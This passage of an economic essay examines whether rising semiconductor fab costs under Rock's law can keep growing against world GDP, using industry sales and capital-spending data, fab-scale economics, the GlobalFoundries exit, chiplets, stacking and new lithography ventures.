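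Correcting the inflation mistake while keeping Rock's law reduces the slowdown factor only from 6.3 to 5.6. The choice of growth rate has a larger effect. Fab costs have grown by 11–13% a year in recent decades, and at those rates the factor is between 3 and 4. The inflation rate of 1.9% is a little low for the United States over this period, and a higher one would reduce the real factors slightly.

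Both corrected comparisons give the same crossover date, because the date depends on the difference between the two growth rates rather than their ratio, and inflation cancels out of the difference. Under Rock's law, a single fab would cost as much as annual world GDP in about 2087, eight years later than in the original calculation. If fab costs grow by 13% a year, this would happen in about 2132.

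All of these factors use the price of a whole fab. If the world needed the same amount of new wafer capacity each year, spending would grow only as fast as the price of capacity. The 3.5% a year estimated above is slower than nominal GDP growth, so a stable share of world output would not slow chip progress. But chip makers have been adding capacity as well as paying more for it, so the argument depends on total industry spending.

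## What share of world output do chips and fabs take, and can it grow?

Chip makers will spend roughly $220 billion on fabs and equipment in 2026, or about 0.18% of world GDP. They spent about the same share in 2000, when a leading fab cost $2 billion, compared with $30 billion now. Chip sales, by contrast, stayed below 0.7% of world GDP until 2025 and then more than doubled to 1.4% in a single year, mostly because memory chips became far more expensive. How much further fab spending can rise depends largely on whether buyers will keep paying that much for chips.

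### The price of one fab and the bill for all of them

The world economy has to pay for all fabs together, so the share that matters is

fab spending / world GDP = (price of a fab × number of fabs built each year) / world GDP.

Total spending would buy far fewer leading fabs now than in 2000. The roughly $64 billion spent that year would have bought 32 at $2 billion each, while the $220 billion of spending in 2026 would buy about seven at $30 billion each. These are equivalents rather than counts of actual fabs, since much of the money goes to memory plants, older types of chip and upgrades. The price of a leading fab rose 15-fold over the period, but total spending rose only about 3.5-fold, slightly less than nominal world GDP.

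The argument's fourth premise, that companies keep building about as many leading fabs as before, does not fit the past 26 years. Companies could build fewer because each new fab processed much more silicon than the old ones.

This can't go on forever, because the number of fabs cannot fall below one. If the price of a fab doubles every four years and nominal GDP doubles every 15 years, the number of fabs that a constant share of GDP can buy halves every 5.5 years. Going from seven fabs a year to one would take about 16 years. If fab prices kept rising at the slower rate seen since 2003, it would take about 28 years.

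In practice the number of fabs would probably stop falling earlier, because memory and processors need different fabs, customers want more than one supplier, and governments want factories on their own soil. At the moment the number is rising. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, described 13 fabs under construction in Taiwan over the next several years, some for packaging chips, and new 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which he said would probably pay for four or more plants. That is up to $25 billion each, in line with other recent prices.

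### Chip sales and capital spending since 1986

Two industry bodies publish most of the figures needed to calculate the shares. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) counts sales of finished chips. It leaves out TSMC's manufacturing charges because chip design companies include them in their prices. SEMI counts sales of chip-making equipment.

Capital spending includes buildings as well as equipment. SEMI (2026) forecast in July that equipment sales would reach $165.9 billion in 2026, including $22 billion for testing and packaging. Buildings make up 20–30% of the cost of a fab. If equipment is the other 75% or so, total capital spending is about a third higher than equipment sales, or $221 billion. The table uses this method for every year, so its figures for capital spending could easily be off by a tenth or more.

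| Year | World GDP | Chip sales | Share of GDP | Capital spending (estimate) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $15 trillion | $26 billion | 0.17% | – | – |
| 1995 | $31 trillion | $151 billion | 0.49% | – | – |
| 2000 | $34 trillion | $228 billion | 0.67% | $64 billion | 0.19% |
| 2005 | $48 trillion | $227 billion | 0.47% | $44 billion | 0.09% |
| 2018 | $87.2 trillion | $469 billion | 0.54% | $86 billion | 0.10% |
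| 2024 | $111.6 trillion | $631 billion | 0.56% | $156 billion | 0.14% |
| 2025 | $118.2 trillion | $796 billion | 0.67% | $180 billion | 0.15% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $126.3 trillion | $1,803 billion | 1.43% | $221 billion | 0.18% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $131.9 trillion | $2,599 billion | 1.97% | $268 billion | 0.20% |

GDP figures from 2018 onward come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, and those before 2018 are rounded. The IMF's October data put 2026 GDP slightly higher, at $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Using that figure would lower the chip sales share to 1.41%. Mark Pinto of the chip maker Agere gave the 1995 and 2000 chip sales figures at a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The WSTS figure for 2000 is lower, at about $204 billion, or 0.6%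 of GDP.

WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives sales for 2025, and its *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) gives sales for 2024. The latest forecasts come from EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

WSTS raised its forecast for global semiconductor sales in 2026 from $975 billion in December 2025 to $1.51 trillion by June and $1.80 trillion by December 2026. The last figure should be close, because sales had already passed $1 trillion by August, as EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports. The forecast for 2027 is much less reliable. WSTS raised it from $1.9 trillion to $2.6 trillion within six months, and it could fall as quickly.

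Capital spending has changed less as a share of GDP. It roughly halved after the dot-com boom, stayed low for more than a decade and has now climbed back to its 2000 level. The recent climb has been steep. The growth rate reported in SEMI (2025) implies equipment sales of about $117 billion in 2024, and SEMI's 2026 forecast puts them at $229.5 billion in 2028. Sales across the industry would then almost double in four years, the same pace that Rock's law gives for the cost of a single fab.

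The slowdown factor therefore depends heavily on the starting year. The table below uses total spending instead of the price of a fab, and adjusts both spending and GDP for inflation of 1.9% a year.

| Period | Growth in total spending | Growth in world GDP | Slowdown factor, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2026 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.9 |
| 2005–2026 | 8.0% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 2018–2026 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 3.6 |

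The growth rates are nominal. The comparison from 2000 seems the fairest for the long run because it starts and ends in boom years, and it shows no slowdown. Starting in a quiet year such as 2005 or 2018 counts the recovery as part of the trend.

The LessWrong commenter treated a stable share as something that would slow chip progress in the future, but the share in 2026 is about what it was in 2000, and it was lower in between. Chip progress over those 26 years therefore happened without a lasting increase in the share of world output spent on fabs. Applying a slowdown factor of six to the recent trend would count the same limit twice. But if chip makers spent a fifth of their sales on fabs in 1986, that was only about 0.03% of world GDP, so the share rose roughly sixfold between then and 2000.

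### Moore's one per cent

Moore's trend line put chips at 1% of world output by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. As he expected, the industry fell short of it. Sales were about 0.47% of world GDP in 2005 and 0.67% in 2025, about a fifteenth of the 10% on the trend line.

His starting point of 0.1% in 1986 was too low, since sales of $26 billion were closer to 0.2% of world output. But his forecast missed mainly because sales stopped growing. They were no higher in 2005 than in 2000, although the world economy had grown by 40% in dollar terms.

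Moore doubted that the industry could grow much beyond 1% of world output, and for three decades it did not. But sales reach 1.4% in 2026 and are forecast to reach almost 2% in 2027.

The evidence for Moore's ceiling was never strong. Measured by sales, his claim that cars never came close to 1% of world GDP is wrong. Car makers produced about 50 million vehicles in 1995, which at $15,000 each would have brought in $750 billion, or 2.4% of world GDP. Moore may have meant value added, which excludes the materials and parts that car makers buy from suppliers. But he compared cars with the semiconductor industry's sales, and car sales were about five times as large.

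The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, which at $70 a barrel costs $2.6 trillion a year. WSTS forecasts the same amount for chip sales in 2027. Buyers have spent that much on oil for years, so it is possible for one widely used input to take 2% of world output.

Chip manufacturing had also reached almost 1% of US GDP by 2000, up from 0.09% in 1965, according to the National Academies. It was then the country's largest manufacturing industry by value added. However, the United States made about a third of the world's chips and sold many of them abroad. A country can specialise in chips and export the surplus, but the world as a whole has to buy all the chips it makes.

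### Higher prices or more chips?

Chip sales have grown in 2026 mostly because memory prices rose, and partly because chip makers produced more.

WSTS expects memory sales to grow 345%, from $230 billion to $1,023 billion, and sales of all other chips to grow 38%, from $566 billion to $780 billion. Memory therefore accounts for almost 80% of the expected increase. In August, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast lower totals but a similar pattern, with memory sales rising from $220 billion to $837 billion and other sales rising 22%.

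Memory makers cannot have produced nearly four times as many chips, because a fab takes years to build and SEMI's figures imply that they spent only about 37% more on equipment in 2026 than in 2025. IANS's *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027* (2026) quotes Gartner's explanation, which includes a "stronger-than-anticipated memory pricing cycle". When AI data centres need more memory than existing fabs can make, buyers bid up the price of the available supply.

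By a rough calculation, chip sales would have stayed under Moore's 1% of world GDP in 2026 if memory prices had not risen. If memory makers had shipped 20% more memory than in 2025 at 2025 prices, their sales would have been $276 billion. Total chip sales would then have been $1,056 billion, or 0.84% of world GDP instead of 1.43%. Even with 40% more memory shipped, the share would have been only 0.87%.

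Even at 2025 memory prices, chip sales would probably reach just over 1% of world GDP in 2027, up from 0.5–0.6% in recent years. WSTS forecasts a little over $1.5 trillion for memory that year, which leaves about $1.1 trillion for other chips. The 1% estimate adds memory sales to that $1.1 trillion, assuming that memory output rises another 20% and sells at 2025 prices. Some of the increase is real growth, but some must come from higher prices for other chips. TSMC had an operating margin of 60% in the second quarter of 2026, so its customers were paying far more than their chips cost to make.

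The jump in prices also lowered the share of sales that chip makers invest. By the estimates above, capital spending was 25% of sales in 2024, 23% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. The share fell most for memory makers, whose equipment purchases went from about 17% of their sales to 5%, even though they bought more equipment than the year before.

TSMC moved in the opposite direction. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts its capital spending at around 30% of revenue over the previous three years. In July 2026 the company raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, more than a quarter of the industry's total. Its capital spending in the second quarter was $15.7 billion, or 39% of its $40.2 billion revenue. About 70–80% of the budget goes to advanced processes, which would pay for about one and a half fabs at $30 billion each.

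The chip industry as a whole currently has enough money for fabs. If chip makers invested the same share of their sales in 2026 as in 2025, 23%, they would spend more than $400 billion, or 0.33% of world GDP. The short-run constraint is time. TSMC says developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. Companies also have to judge whether today's prices will last long enough to pay for a fab that opens several years later.

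### How many years of Rock's law are left?

Suppose that total spending on fabs starts at 0.175% of world GDP in 2026 and grows as fast as Rock's law, doubling every four years, while nominal GDP doubles every 15. The share then completes 1/4 − 1/15 = 0.183 doublings a year. The time until it reaches a given ceiling is

years = log₂(ceiling / 0.175%) / 0.183.

The share has to double 2.5 times to reach a ceiling of 1%, which takes almost 14 years. Reaching a ceiling of 2% takes one more doubling, or another 5.5 years. The table also shows the two slower growth rates for fab prices. Its second column gives the chip sales each ceiling would require if chip makers invested 30% of their sales, as TSMC has done.

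| Fab spending as a share of GDP | Chip sales needed, as a share of GDP | Years at Rock's law | Years at 13% a year | Years at 11% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.6% | 2% | 10 | 16 | 21 |
| 1% | 3.3% | 14 | 23 | 30 |
| 2% | 6.7% | 19 | 32 | 42 |

All of these dates come well before the late 2070s or 2080s, when a single fab would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Even with a generous ceiling of 2%, Rock's law for total spending would stop holding around 2045.

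The main reason to doubt the higher ceilings is the chip sales they would require, shown in the sales column. For fabs to take 1% of world GDP, buyers would have to spend over 3% of it on chips, more than twice the record share of 2026. If chip makers invested only 20% of sales, buyers would have to spend 5%. The 0.3% ceiling follows from Moore's doubts that chip sales could pass 1% of world GDP, and under Rock's law fabs would reach it by about 2030.

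The estimates depend far more on the growth rate of spending than on the starting share. If the true share for 2026 were 0.15% or 0.2%, each date calculated at the Rock's law growth rate would move by only about a year. But total spending grew by only 4.9% a year between 2000 and 2026. If it returned to that rate, it would not reach any of these ceilings, because world GDP would grow about as fast.

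The table also assumes that companies keep building the equivalent of about seven leading fabs a year. By the time spending reached 1% of world GDP, each fab would cost more than $300 billion.

### Railways, telecoms and energy

Past investment booms show that the world can put much more than 0.18% of its output into one kind of equipment. British investment in railways peaked at about 6–7% of national output in 1847. In 2000, American telecoms companies invested around 1% of US GDP. World energy investment, which ranges from oil wells to power grids and solar panels, was about $3.3 trillion in 2025, or 2.8% of world GDP.

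The railway and telecoms figures are shares of a single country's GDP, so comparing them with fabs' share of world GDP makes fabs look smaller than they are. Britain produced less than a tenth of world output in the 1840s, so its railway boom took less than 0.7% of world GDP. American telecoms investment in 2000 was about 0.3% of world GDP. Spending on fabs could pass that share within five years if it grew at the pace of Rock's law, though the telecoms figure excludes investment in other countries.

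How long the spending lasted matters as much as its peak. British railway investment fell steeply within a few years of 1847, and American telecoms investment fell after 2000. A railway can run for decades, so Britain could invest less after the boom and still keep its trains. The chip industry can't cut back like this if it is to keep following Rock's law, because each new node needs new equipment and costs more than the last.

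Energy is a better comparison because its share of world output has stayed high for a long time. Companies keep investing because wells run dry, plants wear out and customers pay for energy every year. If chips became as essential to production as energy, fabs could plausibly take 1% of world output for decades. But the comparison supports only the possibility of such a share, since world spending on energy, which funds that investment, is many times larger than spending on chips.

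### Has AI raised the ceiling?

Moore thought of chips as parts for electronic goods, which compete with everything else that people buy. If AI systems can do work that companies now pay people to do, then chips also compete for the money spent on wages, which make up around half of world output. A company could spend more on computing and still save money if its spending on staff fell by a larger amount. On this view, the old share of 0.5–0.7% is a poor guide to future spending on chips.

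Some recent forecasts fit this. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. WSTS expects sales of logic chips, the kind that process data, to rise by 55% in 2026 and another 49% in 2027, so the growth isn't confined to memory.

TSMC is also committing money for longer than a short boom would justify. With the latest $100 billion, its planned investment in Arizona comes to $265 billion. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts that capital spending over the next three years would be much higher than over the past three. Management attributed the increase to long-term commitments from customers (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*). TSMC has good information about its customers' plans because it works with them years ahead, but because it sells to AI firms, it hears from the people most optimistic about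 AI.

There are also good reasons to expect a bust. Chip sales reached about 0.6–0.7% of world GDP in 2000, then fell and didn't pass that level again until 2025. Capital spending halved as a share of GDP between 2000 and 2005. Memory is especially prone to such swings, because its makers sell similar products and tend to expand at the same time when prices are high. They now spend only 5% of sales on equipment, so they can easily afford to expand. IANS reports that Gartner expects new capacity in 2027 but thinks supply will stay tight. If that capacity arrives as AI companies cut their orders, prices could fall as fast as they rose.

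In January, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) named a re-evaluation of expectations about technology among the main dangers to world growth. *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) described a "technology upcycle" and warned of a repricing in financial markets.

TSMC has also left itself room to slow its investment. Huang declined to give a spending figure for the years after 2026, and Wei said the Arizona schedule would depend on the market. In October the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but kept its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). High chip prices are already hurting demand outside AI. Wei said makers of consumer goods and other price-sensitive products were struggling with component costs. So some of the spending on AI chips displaces spending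 on other chips, which limits how far total sales can rise.

If chip sales settle at 2% of world GDP and chip makers invest 30% of that revenue in fabs, fab spending can rise to 0.6% of GDP, which lets it grow at the rate of Rock's law for about ten years. If sales fall back to 0.7% of GDP, the same 30% share limits fab spending to 0.21%, which it would reach in less than two years at that rate.

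Part of the recent rise in chip sales as a share of world GDP will probably last. Memory prices are unlikely to stay at several times their 2025 level once many new fabs open, but sales of other chips have also grown a lot, and that growth started before memory prices jumped. At 2025 memory prices, chip sales would be just over 1% of world GDP in 2027, about twice their 2018 share. That would support fab spending of around 0.3% of GDP, enough for fab costs to keep rising at the pace of Rock's law for about four more years. The limit would be higher only if AI companies earned enough from their customers to keep buying chips on this scale after the current round of data centres is finished.

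## Could the industry build smaller or cheaper fabs instead?

Chip makers could probably build leading-edge fabs at half their present size and pay only about 7% more per wafer. That would help a company that can't raise $30 billion for a single fab, but the world would spend more in total for the same number of wafers. Lowering that total requires a cheaper way to make transistors. Chip makers already save money by joining several small chips into one product. New kinds of lithography might save much more, but no one has yet used them to make an advanced processor.

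### The exchange under the comment

In the LessWrong discussion, another reader objected that fabs had become more productive as well as more expensive, so the cost of a chip had stayed fairly steady. Huge fabs might be the best choice only as long as companies can raise the money for them. When they no longer can, they could build cheaper fabs with lower output and accept some loss of efficiency. The reader thought transistor density would then keep growing, though not at the current pace of Moore's law.

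The record up to 2010 supports the objection. In *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, Hutcheson (2010) rejected a forecast of $100 billion fabs, citing a new Toshiba flash memory plant. The plant cost $8.5 billion but could process 240,000 wafers a month, which works out to about $3.5 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Memory makers had been paying that much for ten years. According to Hutcheson, depreciation per wafer had been flat for twenty years.

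The cost of capacity has since risen. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at TSMC's 5 nm node and costs $28–30 billion at its 2 nm node. The two nodes entered production about five years apart, so the cost rose by 12–13% a year. Recent fabs are more expensive mainly because each wafer needs more equipment, and building smaller fabs doesn't reduce the equipment needed per wafer.

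The commenter replied that fabs are already at the most efficient size their owners can afford, so a cheaper fab makes fewer chips per dollar. Suppose the world economy could pay for two fabs in one decade, each making X chips a year, but only 0.02 fabs in a later decade, at 100X chips per fab. Multiplying gives an output of 2X in both decades, but as the commenter put it, "You can't make 0.02 fabs." A company might build one fab for a fiftieth of the price, but the commenter expected it to make far fewer than a fiftieth as many chips.

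The main example was the EUV machine. A laser of half the strength would not turn the tin into plasma, so a half-size machine would print nothing. But a fab can halve its output by buying half as many machines. The commenter estimated that a leading fab might have ten of them. Such a fab could shrink to about a tenth of its size before its last machine stood partly idle.

The commenter also doubted that density would keep growing if companies spent less. Engineers learn to make denser chips partly by running large numbers of wafers, so smaller fabs could slow that learning too. The other reader accepted this and said the open question was how much efficiency smaller fabs would lose. The commenter had no figures to offer because most of the data are proprietary.

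### How large does a fab have to be?

A factory's minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which its cost per unit is close to the minimum. For fabs, this scale depends first on how well the numbers of different machines are balanced.

The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?* explains the matching problem with an imaginary fab that paints its wafers. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painter two and a dryer seven. With 14 sanders, 21 painters and 6 dryers, the fab processes 42 wafers an hour and every machine is fully used. No smaller fab can match its machines perfectly, although some come close. A fab processing 21 wafers an hour needs 7 sanders, 3 dryers and 11 painters, with half of one painter's capacity unused. A fab processing three wafers an hour needs one sander, two painters and one dryer, but the painters are idle a quarter of the time and the dryer more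 than half.

Scotten Jones of the consultancy IC Knowledge modelled the effect for real flash memory fabs. Compared with a fab that processes a million wafers a month, the cost per wafer is 1% higher at 250,000 wafers, 5% higher at 70,000 and 50% higher at 8,000. A simple formula comes close to all three results:

cost per wafer ≈ c × (1 + 4,000 / n),

where n is the number of wafers per month and c is the cost per wafer in an extremely large fab. It is the formula for a fab with a fixed monthly cost equal to the cost of 4,000 wafers. Each halving of the fab therefore hurts more than the last:

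| Wafers per month | Extra cost per wafer, compared with an extremely large fab | Increase over a fab twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 8% | 4% |
| 25,000 | 16% | 7% |
| 12,500 | 32% | 14% |
| 6,250 | 64% | 24% |

These numbers support the objector on moderately smaller fabs and the commenter on tiny ones. The Memory Guy puts depreciation at about half the cost of a flash wafer. If the whole 50% penalty at 8,000 wafers comes from depreciation, the small fab needs twice as much capital per wafer as the million-wafer fab. It would cost about 1/60 as much to build and produce 1/125 as many wafers.

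Even this penalty occurs only once, unless companies have to keep shrinking their fabs to afford each new node. If computing per dollar doubles every 3.5 years, a 50% increase in cost sets progress back by about two years, but later doublings still take 3.5 years each.

Flash memory is an imperfect guide to processors, which need EUV machines and more varied steps. But Jones (2018), in *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained*, found a similarly shaped curve for a 7 nm processor fab in the United States. A fab with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month was past the steepest part of the curve, but each wafer still cost several hundred dollars more than at a much larger fab. At the end of 2017, the average 300-millimetre fab making chips for other companies had a capacity of about 34,000 wafers a month.

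Learning from volume is harder to measure. When yields drop, engineers have to find the faulty step among hundreds, and they find it sooner if they can compare more wafers. *Megafabs* (2008), from VLSI Research's newsletter The Chip Insider, gives this as one reason for building fabs that process at least 80,000 wafers a month. It argues that most of the reasons are managerial and that simple economies of scale don't explain such fabs. A large site has spare capacity for urgent orders, a broken tool disrupts it less, and the company needs fewer fab managers. If this is right, companies that ran short of money could build somewhat smaller fabs without losing much.

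Research is the other large fixed cost. Suppose a new process costs $5 billion to develop and stays in use for five years. A company that makes 15,000 wafers a month has to recover about $5,600 from each wafer, while one that makes 150,000 has to recover about $560. This favours large companies more than large fabs, because a company with ten small fabs can use the same process in all of them.

### Fewer companies at the leading edge

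The number of companies at the leading edge has fallen as costs have risen. *Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else's chips* counts more than 20 in 2001 and only two after Intel fell behind. Will Hunt, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in the article that huge capital costs leave little room at the leading edge. In 2023, the Hoover Institution still counted Intel, along with TSMC and Samsung, among the three companies that could make processors below 10 nm on a commercial scale.

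GlobalFoundries was the last company to leave the leading edge, putting its 7 nm process on hold indefinitely in August 2018 (GlobalFoundries 2018). That left three companies there (IEEE Spectrum, *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*). Development had been going well, according to Jones, but the company needed another $3 billion to reach a capacity of just 12,000 wafers a month and could fund only half of that from its own cash flow. Its operating loss had grown from 8% of revenue in 2016 to 27% in 2017.

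Small scale also put off customers. Tom Caulfield, the new chief executive, visited them and found that many had no plans to use 7 nm, and that those that did wanted more wafers than GlobalFoundries could supply. In Samuel Moore's interview for IEEE Spectrum, *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*, chief technology officer Gary Patton said that returns were eroding because each node had fewer customers and cost more to develop.

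AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* reports that the company had only one leading-edge fab, so it could spread its research costs over at most 60,000 wafers a month. Its owner, the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, had already spent well over $20 billion on the company in ten years.

The GlobalFoundries case is better evidence for a minimum size of company than for a minimum size of fab. It also shows that financial limits can affect a chip maker long before fabs take up a large share of world output. Three billion dollars was less than 0.004% of world GDP in 2018, but GlobalFoundries stopped because it did not expect to earn the money back.

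Companies have partly avoided the problem by sharing fabs. According to the WTO, the rising cost of fabs was a key reason the industry split into companies that design chips and companies that make them. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC combines orders from many designers, which keeps its machines busy and spreads its research costs. The economics blog Conversable Economist cites an estimate that TSMC's capital and research spending together often exceed 40–60% of its revenue. Few companies could pay that much by selling only their own chips.

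Intel warned in a July 2025 filing, quoted in CRN's *Intel*, that developing its next process, 14A, might not be economical without a "significant external customer". By early 2026 it was telling shareholders that 14A was on track and that it was in talks with several possible customers.

Intel has since found a large licensee for 14A in Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies are building in Texas, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reported in October. Musk's team will build and run the plant, which will make, package and test processors and memory. The licence spares Terafab the cost of developing its own process and lets Intel spread its research costs over more output.

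Terafab, however, is starting large. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gives an initial investment of $16.8 billion and a planned 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. The total could reach $119 billion, according to Jin (2026) in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*. That is more than half of what all chip makers will spend on fabs and equipment in 2026. Construction has only just begun, so the plans show what size the owners think is efficient, but we don't yet know whether they are right.

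### When a year's budget buys only one fab

At the pace of Rock's law, a constant share of world GDP would pay for only one new fab a year after about 16 years. Smaller budgets reach that point sooner. If the price of a fab doubles every d years, a budget that buys N fabs a year today and grows with nominal GDP will buy exactly one after

years = log₂(N) / (1/d − 1/15).

Leading-edge processors probably get about a third of the industry's spending, or $75 billion, since TSMC alone is spending $42–51 billion on advanced processes this year. The table uses a cost of $30 billion for a fab today and shows how many years until each budget would pay for only one fab.

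| Budget in 2026 | Fabs it buys | Years under Rock's law (d = 4) | Years at 13% a year (d = 5.7) | Years at 11% a year (d = 6.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip makers, $221 billion | 7.4 | 16 | 26 | 34 |
| Leading-edge processors, $75 billion | 2.5 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| TSMC's advanced processes, $46 billion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The 13% column seems the most realistic because it matches the recent rise in the price of capacity. At that rate, the world's budget for leading-edge processors would buy one new fab a year by about 2038.

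The industry wouldn't have to stop at that point, because a budget that covers half a fab a year still buys one every two years, and companies need a new generation of equipment only when a new node arrives. If the industry built one fab every two and a half years, the times in the middle row would double to 14, 24 and 31 years. Halving the size of each fab would add about five more years under Rock's law and about eight at 13%.

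Competition would suffer much earlier. Two companies can't each build a new fab every year if there is money for only one. There have been three leading companies since 2018, but one of them publicly considered giving up in 2025.

Building fewer fabs did little harm while each new one processed more silicon. But fabs have recently become more expensive mostly without gaining capacity, so a fixed share of GDP would limit the supply of new wafers well before the need to build fabs in whole numbers became a constraint.

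### Stacking transistors

A chip with two layers of transistors has twice as many per square millimetre, even if the transistors don't shrink. Another reader in the LessWrong thread suggested stacking layers as the natural way to continue and asked whether such chips would overheat. The commenter thought heat wouldn't be a problem until much later. The immediate obstacle was that every known way to make several layers of transistors needed a roughly proportional number of processing passes.

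The extra passes also reduce yield. In the commenter's example, each pass has a 1% chance of ruining a chip, so about 90% of chips work after ten passes and 82% after twenty. If the second layer doubles both the processing cost and the number of transistors, the lower yield raises the cost per working transistor by about 11%. The two layers share one wafer and one package, which offsets some of that increase.

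Flash memory is best suited to stacking, because its layers are regular and it works well with features of about 40 nm, which don't require EUV machines. Manufacturers can etch holes through many layers at once, although they still have to deposit each layer separately. The commenter believed that a single stack could not go much beyond 128 layers, after which manufacturers would have to put one stack on top of another. They now do this, and mass-produce flash chips with more than 300 layers.

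Processors are much harder to stack because their wiring is irregular and they need the finest features. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have shown experimental pairs of transistors, one directly above the other, but none of them sells processors made this way. Such pairs would raise density, but they would cut the cost per transistor only if engineers could form both transistors at once in many of the manufacturing steps.

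### Joining small chips together

Chiplets are small chips that a manufacturer connects inside one package so that they work as a single large chip. They save money because a speck of dust ruins only one small chip instead of a whole large one. If 95% of 100-square-millimetre chips work, then about 66% of 800-square-millimetre chips work (0.95⁸). A manufacturer that makes eight small chips instead, and tests them before assembly, needs about 30% less silicon for each finished product.

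If 80% of the small chips worked, as on some new processes, only 17% of the large chips would work, and the saving would be almost 80%. Assembly failures offset part of this saving. If each of the eight connections succeeds 99% of the time, 8% of the finished products fail, and each failure wastes good chips.

Chiplets are already a commercial success. AMD has used them in its processors for years, and Nvidia's leading AI chips since 2024 have each joined two very large pieces of silicon. Designers can also leave less demanding parts of a product on an older node, made in fabs whose cost has already been written off. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* predicts that such fabs will stay in production for longer. GlobalFoundries chose packaging as one of its alternatives to competing at 7 nm.

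But better yield can save only the cost of silicon that would otherwise be wasted. Once an 800-square-millimetre product wastes only 5% of its silicon, splitting it into even smaller pieces saves almost nothing more. Chiplets can therefore lower costs substantially once, while Moore's law requires a similar improvement every few years. The most demanding chiplets still come from leading-edge fabs.

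### Cheaper lithography

The largest promised savings come from companies that want to replace or improve EUV machines, which now cost up to about $380 million each. Substrate, an American start-up, uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. Its founder, James Proud, says the method could cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from about $100,000 to $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to TrendForce (2025).

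The starting figure of $100,000 per wafer exaggerates the saving. It is Substrate's own projection for 2030, when the company also expects a fab to cost $50 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. TSMC currently charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, so $10,000 would be a third of today's price, not a tenth.

Even this would be hard to achieve with a new lithography machine alone. Jones put depreciation at roughly 60% of the cost of a leading-edge wafer. If that share still holds, a fab that got its building and all its machines for free would save only 60%, and lithography machines are just part of the equipment. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* modelled the effect of Substrate's machine on a 5 nm-class process and found a saving of 25% under the most favourable assumptions, against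 a claimed 50%. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate, which makes its lower figure more credible.

The results Substrate has reported are much more modest. Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* lists a pattern of contacts 12 nm across and connecting holes 30 nm apart. These are test patterns, whereas a working chip needs dozens of aligned layers, printed quickly and with few defects. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* describes a report in which Fox Chapel Research questions the technology and the founders' record. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) describes the company's chances as low, partly because ASML took decades to develop its own machines.

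Other X-ray projects are at an earlier stage. Inversion Semiconductor, based in San Francisco, plans to use a powerful laser and a plasma to make electrons give off light close to X-rays. The company hopes to make chips 15 times faster, according to 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026). Its laser is about 30 metres long, and it says even a test machine is several years away. It has raised $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 government award with a national laboratory, which together come to about what ASML spends on research every two hours.

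xLight has more money behind it and a less radical plan. It wants to build a better source of EUV light, and in June 2026 it was raising $350 million, as reported by Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. Its source is a particle accelerator that would feed many lithography machines at once. If it works, it could lower the cost of each exposure, but it would favour even larger fabs, because a small fab would have too few machines to share the accelerator.

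Nanoimprint lithography needs no expensive light source because it presses a patterned stamp into a soft coating on the wafer. In June 2026 a Chinese start-up said it could mass-produce optical chips this way, without DUV machines. *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company had produced 8-inch wafers and claimed to have cut costs by 90%. That claimed saving is for optical chips, which guide light and need far fewer fine layers than a processor. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports disagreement over whether nanoimprint can reach high volumes and yields, or work for other kinds of chip. Because the stamp touches every wafer, it can pick up a particle and print the same defect repeatedly.

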